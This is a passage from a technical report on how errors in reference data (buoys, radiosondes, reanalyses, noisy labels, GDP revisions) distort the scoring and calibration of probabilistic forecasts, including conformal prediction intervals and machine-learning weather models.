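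Meteorologists often check the spread of an ensemble with a rank histogram. They sort the 51 members together with the observed value and record its position among the 52. If the observed value comes from the same distribution as the members, each position is equally likely, and over many forecasts the histogram is flat. The histogram is U-shaped if the members are too close together, because the observed value lands at the ends too often, and bell-shaped if they are too scattered, because it lands mostly in the middle. With a correct ensemble, the observed value should lie outside the range of the members in 2/52, or 3.8%, of cases.

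Saetra and colleagues ran 12 experiments with 60,000 forecasts each. In one of the three groups of experiments, the starting points had the right spread. In the other two, the spread was a quarter of the right value or four times the right value. The table gives the shape of the histogram for 11 of the experiments.

| Initial spread of the ensemble | No noise | Noise in the reference only | Same noise in both | Noise in the forecasts only |
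|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flat | U | Flat | Not run |
| Too small | U | U, more pronounced | U | U with a bell in the centre |
| Too large | Bell | U with a bell in the centre | Bell | Bell |

In the first row, which contains the main result, forecasts with the correct spread produced a strongly U-shaped histogram when the reference was noisy, and perturbing the forecasts by the same amount made it flat again. The second row shows that perturbing the members with the correct noise does not hide an ensemble that really is too narrow, since the histogram stayed U-shaped. When the reference was exact and the experimenters perturbed the forecasts anyway, the ends of the histogram fell, which hid part of a real fault. A scorer who overestimates the reference error would make the same mistake.

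In the remaining experiment, the members and the reference were random draws from the same normal distribution. The histogram was nearly flat even though the forecasts had no skill, so a flat histogram is not evidence that forecasts are informative.

The noise in these experiments was large compared with the forecast errors. The range of 51 members is in effect a 96.2% interval, so 3.8% of outcomes would be outliers without noise. For normal forecasts, that share would rise to only 4.2% with r = 0.2, but to about 13% with r = 1. With r = 0.2, noise would add about 200 outliers among 60,000 forecasts, which is enough to detect, but only three or four among 1,000, too few to distinguish from chance.

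The counts of forecasts in each probability class suggest that r was close to 1. Adding the noise to the members raised the share of forecasts with middling probabilities from about 7.5% to 10.6%. This increase of about 40% is what would be expected if the noise was as large as the spread, because it would then widen the spread by a factor of √2. This estimate of r is rough because the spread of a chaotic forecast varies from case to case.

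Saetra and colleagues also drew reliability diagrams, which group forecasts by the probability they gave to an event and plot how often the event happened in each group. Here the event was the distance exceeding its average. For calibrated forecasts, the points lie on the diagonal. When the forecasts had the correct spread, the diagrams looked almost the same whether or not the reference was noisy.

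One reason is the choice of event. With exact observations and the correct spread, 93% of the forecasts fell into the lowest or highest of the 11 probability classes. In those cases the truth was usually far from the threshold, where an error of 2% rarely changes whether the event is recorded as having occurred. An event that was harder to predict would presumably have been more sensitive to the noise.

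The wrong spread, by contrast, made the reliability curves S-shaped. Saetra and colleagues found it hardly possible to tell a noisy reference from a narrow ensemble by the rank histogram, so a U-shaped histogram with a nearly straight reliability curve gives some reason to suspect that the reference is noisy.

Candille and Talagrand compared the two treatments of observation error from the previous section with ignoring the error. Perturbing the ensemble improved reliability and the ROC score, which measures how well forecasts separate occasions when an event happens from those when it doesn't. It had no significant effect on resolution as measured by the Brier score. Treating the observation as a distribution worsened reliability and the ROC score but improved resolution. The two treatments can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same ensemble, and only the comparison with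 the known truth showed that perturbing had recovered the right reliability.

### How often a test rejects a perfect forecast

Bessac and Naveau asked whether a statistical test based on a noisy reference can identify a perfect forecast. They drew the true values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and gave the reference an error variance of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so r was 0.25, 0.35 or 0.5. The test averages the log score over 1,000 verification points and rejects the forecast if the average is too far from the score a perfect forecast would get against the truth. They ran the test 10,000 times for each of several forecasts with different means and spreads.

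The test rejected the perfect forecast too often when it used the ordinary score, and did so more often as the noise increased. When it used the proposed score, which averages over the possible true values given the measurement, it performed about as well as it did with the true values.

When forecasts are scored against the truth, the average of 1,000 log scores has a standard error of 0.022, so a 5% test rejects when the average differs from its expected value by more than 0.044. The reference error raises the expected score by r²/2.

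| Variance of the reference error | r | Rise in the expected log score | Chance of rejecting the perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.063 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 99.8% |

No other forecast does much better. Even a forecast that matches the distribution of the readings has an expected score that is too high by ½ log(1 + r²), or 0.030 in the second row. This is why Bessac and Naveau found that the rejection rate stayed above 5% for every forecast.

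The test is severe because it compares a score with a known target. Outside a simulation, nobody knows what a perfect forecast would have scored. Scorers usually compare two forecasters against the same reference, so most of the r²/2 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The good result for Bessac and Naveau's own score also depends on each forecast being one fixed distribution, used for all 1,000 points. The perfect forecast was the climatology, and their correction has no bias in that case. In the previous section's example of a calibrated daily forecaster, the corrected log score is too high by 0.18, or about eight standard errors with 1,000 forecasts, so the test would reject this perfect forecaster almost every time. The ordinary score is too high by only 0.125. The power study therefore supports the correction for fixed distributions but provides little evidence about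 daily forecasts.

### Simulated comparisons of two forecasters

Hoga and Dimitriadis simulated the more common task of comparing two forecasters. In their process, each value is 0.8 plus a fifth of the previous value plus a normal shock of variance 1. One forecaster uses the right formula but adds random noise to every forecast. The other leaves out the constant, so its forecasts are always 0.8 too low. The two have equal expected squared error when the noise has a variance of 0.64, so a sound test at the 5% level should then reject equal accuracy in about 5% of records.

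Hoga and Dimitriadis simulated records of 50, 100 and 500 forecasts, with 10,000 repetitions, and varied the variance of the reference error from zero to five times that of the target. The test's false-positive rate stayed close to the intended level however noisy the reference was, but noise reduced its power. With the noisiest references, the test detected real differences hardly more often than it found false ones.

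They then repeated the exercise with absolute error, the loss that gave a false difference of 0.0050 in the earlier discussion of robust losses. Because that difference is small, they used records of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 forecasts, with a reference error half as variable as the target. The test now favored one forecaster too often when the two were equally good, and did so more often with longer records. It also became less likely to favor the noisy forecaster when that forecaster was better.

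Even with 20,000 forecasts, a difference of 0.0050 is only about 0.7 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take about 150,000 forecasts, and records that long are rare outside finance.

Kleen studied the same question for whole distributions and, according to Bessac and Naveau, proposed a measure of the difference between scores computed on clean data and on corrupted data.

### Intervals whose width comes from noisy references

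In all these experiments, the noise affected only the evaluation of forecasts that had already been made. Many machine-learning systems now get their intervals from conformal prediction, which sets the width from past errors. If those errors were measured against noisy references, the noise affects the forecast itself.

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. To obtain a 95% interval for a number, the analyst

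1. fits a model on one part of the data;
2. uses the model to predict n further cases that it has not seen, the calibration set;
3. records how far each prediction was from the outcome;
4. sorts these distances and takes the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up;
5. gives every new prediction an interval that extends this distance to either side.

With 99 calibration cases, the analyst takes the 95th smallest distance. A new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 old ones, so at least 95% of the time its distance is no larger than that. This holds even if the model is poor, and for any distribution of errors, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases.

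That requirement fails when the calibration outcomes are noisy references and the user cares about the truth. The interval still contains 95% of new readings, but its coverage of the truth depends on the noise. For normal errors that are independent of the forecast, and a large calibration set:

| r | Excess width of the interval | Coverage of the reference | Coverage of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
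| 0.1 | 0.5% | 95% | 95.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 95% | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 95% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 95% | 99.4% |

This reverses the earlier coverage table, in which intervals that were right for the truth seemed too narrow.

Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, tested this with real human errors. In machine learning, the recorded outcome is called a label. They used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people as a cat, car, ship and so on, and treated the majority vote as the truth. One person's label differed from the majority in about 5% of the pictures. For categories, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval. Sets calibrated on 2,000 majority votes contained the majority vote for a new picture the intended 90% of the time. Sets calibrated on single labels contained it about 93%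 of the time and were larger. For one photograph of a car, the set grew from "car" to "car, ship, cat".

They found the same with numerical ratings. About 200 people had rated each photograph in a large collection for beauty on a scale from 1 to 10. The average over all raters served as the truth, and the average over ten randomly chosen raters served as the reference. Intervals calibrated on 7,778 of the ten-person averages were too wide and contained the full average more than 90% of the time.

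In a simulation with ten categories, they changed 5% of the labels to a random wrong one, and coverage rose from 90% to about 94%. Simple accounting explains the figure. If the sets contain the true label with probability c and a wrong label, where there is one, with probability m, then

0.90 = 0.95c + 0.05m.

If the sets never contained the wrong labels, c would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. They contain a few by chance, which lowers c to about 94%.

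The same equation shows that noise does much more harm when the stated probability is very high. A reference that is wrong 5% of the time is tolerable for calibrating 90% sets but not 99% sets. For the sets to contain 99% of these labels, m would have to be at least 0.8, even if the sets never missed the truth. Since the wrong labels are random, the sets would have to include, on average, at least seven of the nine wrong categories.

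### When the truth is covered at least as often as stated

Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage of the truth is at least the nominal level if, for every distance t, the reading is no more likely than the truth to lie within t of the forecast. This condition means that the noise spreads the observed errors out.

For noise that is symmetric around zero and independent of the truth, they give a condition that is easier to picture. At each end of the interval, the truth must be at least as likely to lie a given distance inside the end as the same distance outside it. Noise moves some values out of the interval and others in. If there are more values just inside the end than just outside, more move out than in, so the interval contains fewer readings than true values. An interval that contains 95% of the readings then contains more than 95% of the true values. Any symmetric distribution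 with a single peak meets the condition if the interval contains its median.

They also simulated noise that the theorem does not cover. The outcomes were mostly small counts, with a large outlier in about one case in 100, and the noise had four shapes and three sizes. Intervals meant to have 90% coverage had at least that much when the noise was symmetric, with light or heavy tails, and when it was skewed but averaged zero. The largest normal noise had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 2.6 for the outcomes. Outliers account for nearly all of the 2.6, and without them it would be about 0.7. The largest noise therefore exceeded the ordinary scatter of the outcomes, which made it a fairly hard test.

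For losses other than coverage, the result can be simpler. Independent noise that averages zero can only raise the average of a convex loss, as it did for the three scores earlier. If the loss is smooth but not convex, and its second derivative always lies between q and Q, then

average loss against Y − Qω²/2 ≤ average loss against X ≤ average loss against Y − qω²/2.

Einbinder and colleagues use this to bound a smoothed version of the miss rate without assuming anything about the shape of the true value's distribution, but the scorer still needs to know ω.

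### Counterexamples

Three kinds of noise were exceptions to this pattern in the same experiments. One always had the same sign, which shifted the intervals upwards, so they missed the true value too often. When the researchers trained the model on clean data and used the noisy data only for calibration, coverage stayed above 90% because the intervals were centred in about the right place.

Contractive noise moved every outcome towards the overall average by a random fraction between zero and a half. This did more fundamental damage, because it made the calibration errors too small and the intervals therefore too narrow. A reference can have this kind of noise when its compilers smooth the data. If each reading lay a quarter of the way from the truth to the forecast, a 95% conformal interval would contain the truth only 86% of the time.

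Weaker dependence can also make intervals too narrow. In the earlier example of a forecaster who shares the polling firm's errors (r = 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5), an interval tuned to contain 95% of that firm's results would contain the truth only 92.8% of the time. The rule that noise makes conformal intervals cautious therefore depends on the same assumption as the corrections in the previous section.

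For categorical outcomes, coverage fell when errors relabelled the rarest category as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues give the example of medical images, where annotators may overlook the few abnormal ones. Suppose 5% of cases are abnormal and all of them are labelled "normal". For these cases, a prediction set that contains "normal" but not "abnormal" counts as correct during calibration but misses the truth. Coverage of the truth could then be as low as 85% for a nominal 90%, with a third of the misses among ill patients.

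Even with symmetric, independent noise, intervals calibrated on noisy readings can miss the truth too often if the truth's distribution has more than one peak. Suppose the truth equals the forecast 85% of the time and is 3 points higher the other 15%, and the reference error has a standard deviation of 1 point. A symmetric interval that contains 90% of the readings extends 2.7 points to either side of the forecast. It contains many of the readings taken when the truth is 3 points higher, but never that higher value, so it covers the truth only 85% of the time. Einbinder and colleagues built a two-peaked distribution to show this failure. Their calibrated intervals missed the truth too often, though the miss rate stayed within their bounds.

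They also prove that for any noise, some measure of distance makes coverage worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), nevertheless argued that correcting for noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. The final paper limits the claim to noise that increases variability, which seems a better summary of the evidence because mislabelled rare cases and smoothed references are not pathological.

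### Removing the excess width

*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) gives a method for narrowing intervals that are too wide. The method tries a series of widths and estimates how often an interval of each width would contain the truth, working backwards from the distribution of the noisy readings using the known distribution of the error. It returns roughly the smallest width whose estimated coverage reaches the nominal level. In the survey example, an ideal version of this method would take a tenth of a point off each side of the interval if the references were surveys of 10,000 people, and two points if they were surveys of 400.

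In other work, forecasts are made one after another, and the forecaster widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers forecasts of categories when a known share of the labels are wrong, uniformly at random. It replaces the usual quantile loss with one whose average over the label noise equals the loss under the true labels. This applies Ferro's idea to tuning instead of scoring. The coverage error after T forecasts then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

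The main objection to such methods is that they require knowing the noise level, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work on uniform noise. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, extend the problem to labels that are missing as well as noisy. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) repeats the warning that a guarantee for noisy labels does not carry over to true labels without further assumptions, and cites a result in which it carries over only for miss rates below some limit.

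### What the experimenter already knows

Simulation can show the effect of a given reference error, but not what error a real reference has. Saetra and colleagues flattened the rank histogram by adding to the forecasts the same noise they had put into the reference. They knew the noise's standard deviation, its normal shape and its independence from the forecast because they had chosen them. The success of the correction confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how well a weather service knows the error of a buoy's measurements.

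The experiments with human labels are more realistic because the labelling mistakes are real. But the truth in these experiments is only the collective opinion of about 50 or 200 people. If most of them misjudge the same blurred photograph, their wrong majority vote is counted as the truth. In the beauty experiment, the ten raters also belonged to the group of 200, so their average could differ from the "truth" only by sampling error.

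With a real record, we can estimate only the sum of the two error variances from the differences between forecast and reference. Suppose a forecaster states a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the differences between forecast and survey have a standard deviation of 2.55. The forecaster may be perfectly calibrated, with a survey error of 0.5 points, or the forecaster's errors may be only 2.29 points and the survey error 1.12, in which case the stated spread is too wide. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which explanation is correct because they wrote the program that generated the data.

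## Weather forecasts scored against instruments and analyses

Weather services score their forecasts against either instrument readings or analyses. Each reading comes from a single place, where a weather station, an ocean buoy or a radiosonde (the instrument package under a weather balloon) recorded it. An analysis is a weather centre's own best estimate of the state of the atmosphere on a regular grid. Errors in readings are mostly unrelated to the forecast's errors and make forecasts look worse than they are, especially in the first few days. Errors in an analysis partly repeat those of forecasts from the same model, which makes those forecasts look better than they are. In a 2026 comparison of wind forecasts in Norway, a physics-based model ranked last of three when scored against an analysis but first when scored against station readings.

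As before, calculations without a named source are original and assume normal distributions.

To make an analysis, a centre takes a forecast from a few hours earlier and corrects it towards the latest observations. With a single observation, the rule is

analysis = short forecast + k × (observation − short forecast),

where k is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the observation is more precise relative to the forecast. Where there are no observations, the analysis is simply the short forecast. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of old observations, and ERA5 is the reanalysis that ECMWF produces.

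Saetra and colleagues explain that centres mostly use analyses because these are easy to obtain and describe the atmosphere at the same scale as the forecast, whereas a buoy measures one spot.

### Waves against buoys

Saetra and colleagues applied the correction from their Lorenz model experiments to ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of ocean waves. They compared the forecasts with measurements from buoys and platforms off the United States, Canada and the British Isles, taken from late 1999 to March 2002. In three-day forecasts, more than 25% of the measured wave heights and more than 35% of the peak periods (the time between crests of the most energetic waves) fell outside the range of the ensemble members, compared with 3.8% for a correct ensemble. In ten-day forecasts, about 15% of the wave heights still fell outside it.

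They then added noise to every ensemble member. For wave height, the noise had a standard deviation of 12% of the height, an unpublished estimate of the buoys' error. For peak period, the standard deviation was one second, partly because the buoys report whole seconds. The share of wave heights outside the ensemble's range fell below 10% at all lead times, and the share of peak periods outside it fell to about 10%.

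The remaining 10% suggests that the ensemble really was too narrow. The two results for wave height also allow a rough estimate of the buoys' contribution. If the shares were exactly 25% and 10%, the reference error was about as large as the ensemble's spread and the forecast error was about one and a half times the spread, so the error ratio r was about 0.7. About 16% of the true wave heights would then have been outside the range. On these assumptions, buoy error caused somewhat less than half of the excess, and adding noise to the members hid part of the ensemble's narrowness.

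The correction also removed most of the ensemble's apparent gain in reliability between day 3 and day 10, leaving the share outside the range almost independent of lead time.

The same paper scores forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 kilometres up, against ECMWF's analysis. The researchers estimated the analysis error from the spread among ten analyses, each made from observations with random errors added. This spread averaged 2.7 metres over Europe, which has many weather balloons, and 3.7 metres over the North Pacific, which has few. Without a correction, the share of outliers peaked at 7% in Europe and 10–12% elsewhere. Adding matching noise to the ensemble members nearly removed a peak around day 1.

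Saetra and colleagues take the regional pattern as support for their explanation. The pattern is suggestive, but forecasts also start from poorer information where weather balloons are scarce, so the ensemble itself may be less reliable there.

### Why short forecasts suffer most

Forecast errors grow with lead time, while an instrument's error stays the same, so r is largest for the shortest forecasts. In 2002, ECMWF's one-day forecast of the 500 hPa height was about as accurate as a radiosonde, which makes r roughly 1.

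Bowler (2008), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification of MOGREPS*, found that observation error reduced the apparent skill of the British Met Office's short-range ensemble forecasts by around one day of lead time. A two-day forecast, for example, would look only as good as a three-day forecast really is. The effect was typically largest at short lead times.

Measurement error can make a one-day forecast look as inaccurate as a two-day forecast. Bowler used an error of 1.6 metres per second for radiosonde winds at 850 hPa, about one and a half kilometres up. As an invented example, suppose the forecast error is 1.5 metres per second after one day and grows by 0.7 with each further day. If these are root-mean-square errors, independent of each other and averaging zero, the one-day forecast will differ from the radiosonde measurement by about 2.2 metres per second,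 the same as the true forecast error after two days.

| Lead time | Forecast error (m/s) | Distance from radiosonde (m/s) | Increase | Apparent loss of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 | 2.2 | 46% | 1.0 day |
| 3 days | 2.9 | 3.3 | 14% | 0.6 day |
| 5 days | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7% | 0.4 day |

Correcting for this requires a value for the observation error, which Bowler says is difficult to estimate. One method compares readings from pairs of stations at various distances and extrapolates the differences to a distance of zero, where only measurement error should remain. Another infers the error from the corrections that a centre makes in a long series of analyses. With 1.6 metres per second of noise added to the ensemble members, the Met Office's rank histogram for three-day wind forecasts was nearly flat.

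### A point reading for an area forecast

In 2020, ECMWF published estimates of representativeness error, here the mismatch between a station's reading and the average over a grid square, for temperature, wind and rain. It used a network of European stations two to ten times as dense as the usual one and divided the map into squares between 20 and 150 kilometres wide. In each square with at least five stations, it compared the individual readings with the square's average. It then used data from four months of 2018 to fit formulas for the scatter of single readings around the average, and checked the formulas on four other months.

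For ECMWF's ensemble, which then had an 18-kilometre grid, the standard deviation for temperature is about

0.4 + 0.3 × h^¼ degrees,

where h is the difference in metres between the station's height and the height of the ground in the model. This comes on top of a standard adjustment of 6.5 degrees per kilometre. With a height difference of 100 metres, the mismatch is about 1.3 degrees. For wind it is 0.76 times the square root of the average speed, or 1.5 metres per second in a wind of 4. For daily rainfall, the formula gives about 4 millimetres when the square's average is 4 millimetres, so a single rain gauge is a very poor guide to the average over a square.

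ECMWF then perturbed the members of its European forecasts for summer 2018 by these amounts and scored them against ordinary stations. One day ahead, the CRPS improved by about 11% for temperature, 15% for wind and 12% for rain. By day 7 the gain for wind was about 6%, and after day 7 the gain for rain was less than 2%.

The wind scores were very misleading without the correction, because the CRPS was about the same one day ahead as fifteen days ahead. After the correction, the score worsened until about day 7 and then levelled off, as one would expect.

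The 15% is the gain from predicting the wind at a point instead of over an area. It does not mean that the original forecasts were 15% better than previously thought. The formulas are also the same all year round, so for wind they overestimate the mismatch in summer and underestimate it in winter.

Whether the mismatch counts as reference error depends on how the truth is defined. If the truth is the average wind over a square, a station is a noisy reference. But a harbour master needs the wind at the harbour, which a well-placed anemometer measures almost exactly, so the mismatch is a shortcoming of the forecast. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) favours scoring at stations partly because most users want forecasts for specific places.

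The mismatch also shrinks as grids become finer. Until 2006, ECMWF's ensemble had an 80-kilometre grid, for which the constant part of the temperature formula is 1.6 degrees instead of 0.4. Part of the later improvement in station scores therefore comes from smaller grid squares rather than from better forecasts of the large-scale weather.

An ensemble will look too narrow at stations if its members represent neither instrument error nor differences within a grid square. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) gives this explanation for a machine-learning ensemble whose error is larger than its spread.

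### Readings taken at a different time

British stations usually record the temperature ten minutes before the hour, while forecasts are for the hour itself. Mittermaier and Stephenson (2015), in *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty*, used readings taken every minute at seven British stations to measure the error this time difference causes. Even a perfect forecast would have an average error of 0.16 to 0.44 degrees, with larger errors inland and in the warmer months. The thermometers' own error is only about 0.1 degrees.

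At Heathrow in June 2013, the temperature changed by an average of 0.22 degrees over ten minutes. Part of this was the regular morning warming and evening cooling, which a forecaster can allow for. The other 0.13 degrees came from passing clouds, fronts and turbulence. The Met Office's adjusted forecasts for Heathrow had average errors of 0.6 to 0.8 degrees in 2014. If the 0.22-degree change is typical, the ten-minute time difference accounts for roughly a tenth of their squared error.

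About 15% of the six-hour forecasts were within 0.1 degrees of the reading. We can't tell which of two such forecasts was closer to the true temperature. For this station, thermometer error is probably a smaller problem for scoring than the time of the reading or the position of the station.

### Choosing a reference for seasonal forecasts

Averaging over a season removes much of the noise from individual readings, but the choice of reference still matters. Ramon and colleagues studied seasonal forecasts of wind speed and found that an arbitrary choice between a reanalysis and station data affects the estimated skill and the ranking of models. They recommend ensemble reanalyses, which provide several equally plausible versions of the past weather. The scorer can estimate ω for each place and date from the spread among these versions, but this estimate excludes errors that all the versions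 share, such as those caused by a mountain range that is too low in the model.

### A model scored against its own analysis

Corrections for noisy readings rely on the readings' errors being independent. Centres often check whether an ensemble's variance matches its mean squared error. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes a version of this check that first subtracts the variance of the observation error from the mean squared error. It works if the observations are unbiased and their errors are unrelated to the forecast and the truth. An analysis from the same model as the forecast does not meet the second condition.

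Suppose a model underestimates the wind in a valley. Its three-day forecast will be too low there, and so will the short forecast that the centre uses to build the analysis. Without good observations in the valley, the analysis keeps most of the error, so the three-day forecast appears to be right when scored against it.

Bowler found signs of this in the Met Office's wind forecasts from November 2006 to January 2007. The forecasts' error was smaller against the centre's own analysis than against radiosondes, even after the radiosondes' estimated error of 1.6 metres per second was subtracted. Either that estimate was too low or the analysis shared errors with the forecasts. A statistical model fitted to the data gave an analysis error of only 0.6 metres per second. In the model, the correlation between the analysis error and the forecast error fell from 0.83 at 12 hours to 0.69 at 24 hours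 and 0.33 at 72 hours.

The next table applies these values to the invented forecaster from the earlier example.

| Lead time | Forecast error (m/s) | Against own analysis | Against an equally precise independent reference | Against radiosondes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.15 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 1.97 |
| 24 hours | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.19 |
| 72 hours | 2.90 | 2.76 | 2.96 | 3.31 |

The analysis is much more precise than a radiosonde, yet scoring against it understates the forecast error by more than a third at 12 hours. At 24 hours, the home model scores 1.17, while a rival centre's equally good forecasts would score 1.62 if their errors were unrelated to those of the analysis. The error that the home model shares with the analysis matters much less by three days.

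The advantage does not extend to every check. Bowler found more outliers in the rank histogram against the analysis than against the radiosondes with noise added to the members. Adding so much noise may have hidden part of a shortage of spread, as it seems to have done for the waves. At the start of a forecast, the analysis is never an outlier, because the centre builds the ensemble symmetrically around it. Saetra and colleagues suggest that this affects rank histograms up to about day 1.

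### Models that learn from their own reference

Most machine-learning weather models are trained on ERA5, start their forecasts from it and are scored against it. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) compared this with scoring a physics-based model against its own analysis. The practice is still common. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (November 2026) uses ERA5 as both the starting point and the truth for all the models it tests. Such models learn ERA5's systematic errors in training, even though they don't contain the physics behind it. If ERA5 underestimates the wind in a fjord every winter, a model that reproduces the error scores better than one that predicts the true wind.

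A model cannot learn errors in the reference data that follow no pattern, so these errors count against its score. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes a fault in ERA5 that looked like a temperature error in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model. ERA5's quality control usually rejected certain observations, and whenever it accepted them, the analysed temperature jumped. These jumps were counted as GraphCast's errors when its forecasts were scored against ERA5.

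Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, scored seven machine-learning models over India against 458 weather stations and several gridded references. Errors in temperature and wind were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Six of the seven models had their smallest errors against ERA5. The exception was Aurora, which was also trained on many other datasets and came closest to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. GraphCast was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to the ECMWF forecasts after that, probably because its final round of training used those forecasts.

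Noise in the station measurements explains only part of the gap between errors against stations and errors against ERA5. The gap widened in percentage terms as forecasts got longer, and 15 days ahead the errors against stations were about twice those against ERA5. Noise alone should have made the percentage gap shrink, because the forecasts' own errors grow with lead time. Perhaps the weather at a station varies more than ERA5's average over a grid square, which would add to the errors of long forecasts against stations.

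Stations aren't always the better reference, though. The models predicted more rain than Indian gauges recorded, and Gupta and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the gauges miss some of the rain, for example because of wind and splashing.

### A ranking that depends on the reference

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a change in ranking. It compares HRES, ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast, with two machine-learning models trained on ERA5, GraphCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3. The test used about 367,000 wind forecasts, 6 to 72 hours ahead, for 12 stations among mountains and fjords between 2016 and 2022. The table below gives root-mean-square errors in metres per second, and its last column was calculated for this report.

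| Model | Against ERA5 | Against stations | Expected at stations if ERA5's errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.31 | 2.89 | 3.01 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| GraphCast | 1.14 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

ERA5 differed from the station readings by 2.71 metres per second, nearly as much as the forecasts did. The last column adds the squares of 2.71 and each model's error against ERA5, which is correct if the forecast's differences from ERA5 are unrelated to ERA5's differences from the stations. For GraphCast, the result matches the measured error against the stations. HRES's measured error was smaller than calculated, so where HRES differed from ERA5, it tended to be closer to the station, and scoring against ERA5 counted those differences as mistakes. The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over stations.

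It also suggests that independent noise alone did not reverse the order. Independent noise of 2.71 metres per second would have cut GraphCast's lead over HRES from 0.17 to 0.07, but GraphCast would still have led, because such noise does not change a ranking by squared error. The reversal requires ERA5's errors to be correlated with the models' errors.

The ranking at the stations is uncertain. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 12 stations, the gap of 0.04 between GraphCast and HRES had a 95% range from −0.07 to 0.16. With so few stations, it is safer to conclude that GraphCast's 13% advantage over HRES disappeared than that HRES is better in general. The comparison may also have disadvantaged HRES, because the researchers used a version of it on a coarser grid than its own.

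For readings of at least 10.8 metres per second, FourCastNet 3 had the smallest error, 5.77 against 6.05 for HRES. All three models predicted winds about 5 metres per second too low. Part of this shortfall comes from selecting cases by the reading. When a reading is high, the wind at the station is often stronger than in the surrounding area, and even a perfect forecast of the area's average would then be too low.

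### Training a forecast on the station's own record

In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared two ensembles that ECMWF runs side by side, one physics-based and one from its machine-learning system AIFS. They scored wind forecasts up to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations around the world, from mid-September to the end of November 2025. The AIFS ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Both did worse than a simple climatology made from each station's latest 50 readings, and both had strongly U-shaped rank histograms.

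Some of the AIFS ensemble's disadvantage may come from its coarser grid, which has a spacing of about 30 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based ensemble. If ECMWF's formula for wind is extended to 9 kilometres, it gives a mismatch with a point reading that is nearly twice as large on the coarser grid. That difference would be more than enough to explain a 4% gap.

Kocsis and Baran then adjusted the forecasts using each station's previous 60 days. In the simpler of their two methods, the new forecast is a normal distribution cut off at zero, with

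centre = a + b² × ensemble mean

variance = c² + d² × ensemble variance.

The constants a and b correct systematic errors at the station. The term c² adds the same variance to every forecast, as a scorer does when perturbing a forecast by ω², but the data determine its size. c² therefore compensates for any lack of spread in the ensemble as well as for noise in the readings, and nobody can tell from c² alone how much is due to each.

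After the adjustment, both systems beat climatology until day 11. The physics-based ensemble kept a significant lead over AIFS only up to day 4 and on day 15, so most of the original gap came from errors that 60 days of station data could correct. The adjusted forecasts predict the station's reading, and the comparison now shows which ensemble is more useful for predicting it.

### Using both references

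Some researchers now score the same forecasts against more than one reference. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses ERA5 for its main results and ECMWF's operational analysis as a check, because a model trained on ERA5 may have an unfair advantage when scored against it. The check helps, but both references come from versions of the same ECMWF model and may share its errors. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review from November, lists the choice of reference among the decisions that can affect a comparison's conclusions.

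Weather stations and radiosondes provide a more independent check than analyses do. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that a new version of AIFS scored better than the old one against both ECMWF's analysis and these instruments. The two references have largely different errors, so it is hard to attribute an improvement against both to errors in either one.

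## Forecasts and estimates judged by later, more precise measurements

Economists and scientists often judge an old forecast or estimate by a later, better measurement. In physics, later values of the fundamental constants have fallen far outside the stated range of older ones 5 to 20 times as often as they should have, and errors in the later values explain very little of this. Error in the reference measurement matters more in economics and psychology. An early GDP figure can make good forecasts look too cautious, and a small replication can leave a false finding looking sound.

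As before, calculations without a named source are original and assume normal distributions.

### News and noise in GDP revisions

Economists have two models of the error in a statistical office's early growth figures, called noise and news.

Under noise, the early figure is true growth plus an error unrelated to it, as in the simple model of the earlier sections. Suppose half of the country's firms have sent in their returns, and the office publishes their average growth unadjusted. Sampling error then makes the early figures more variable than true growth, and an unusually high figure will probably be revised down.

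Under news, the office makes the best possible use of the same returns. It knows that an extreme average from half of the firms is partly luck, so it publishes a figure closer to the usual growth rate. Nobody can then predict the revision from the early figure. With Y for the early figure and ω for the standard deviation of the revision,

X = Y + revision, so variance of Y = variance of X − ω².

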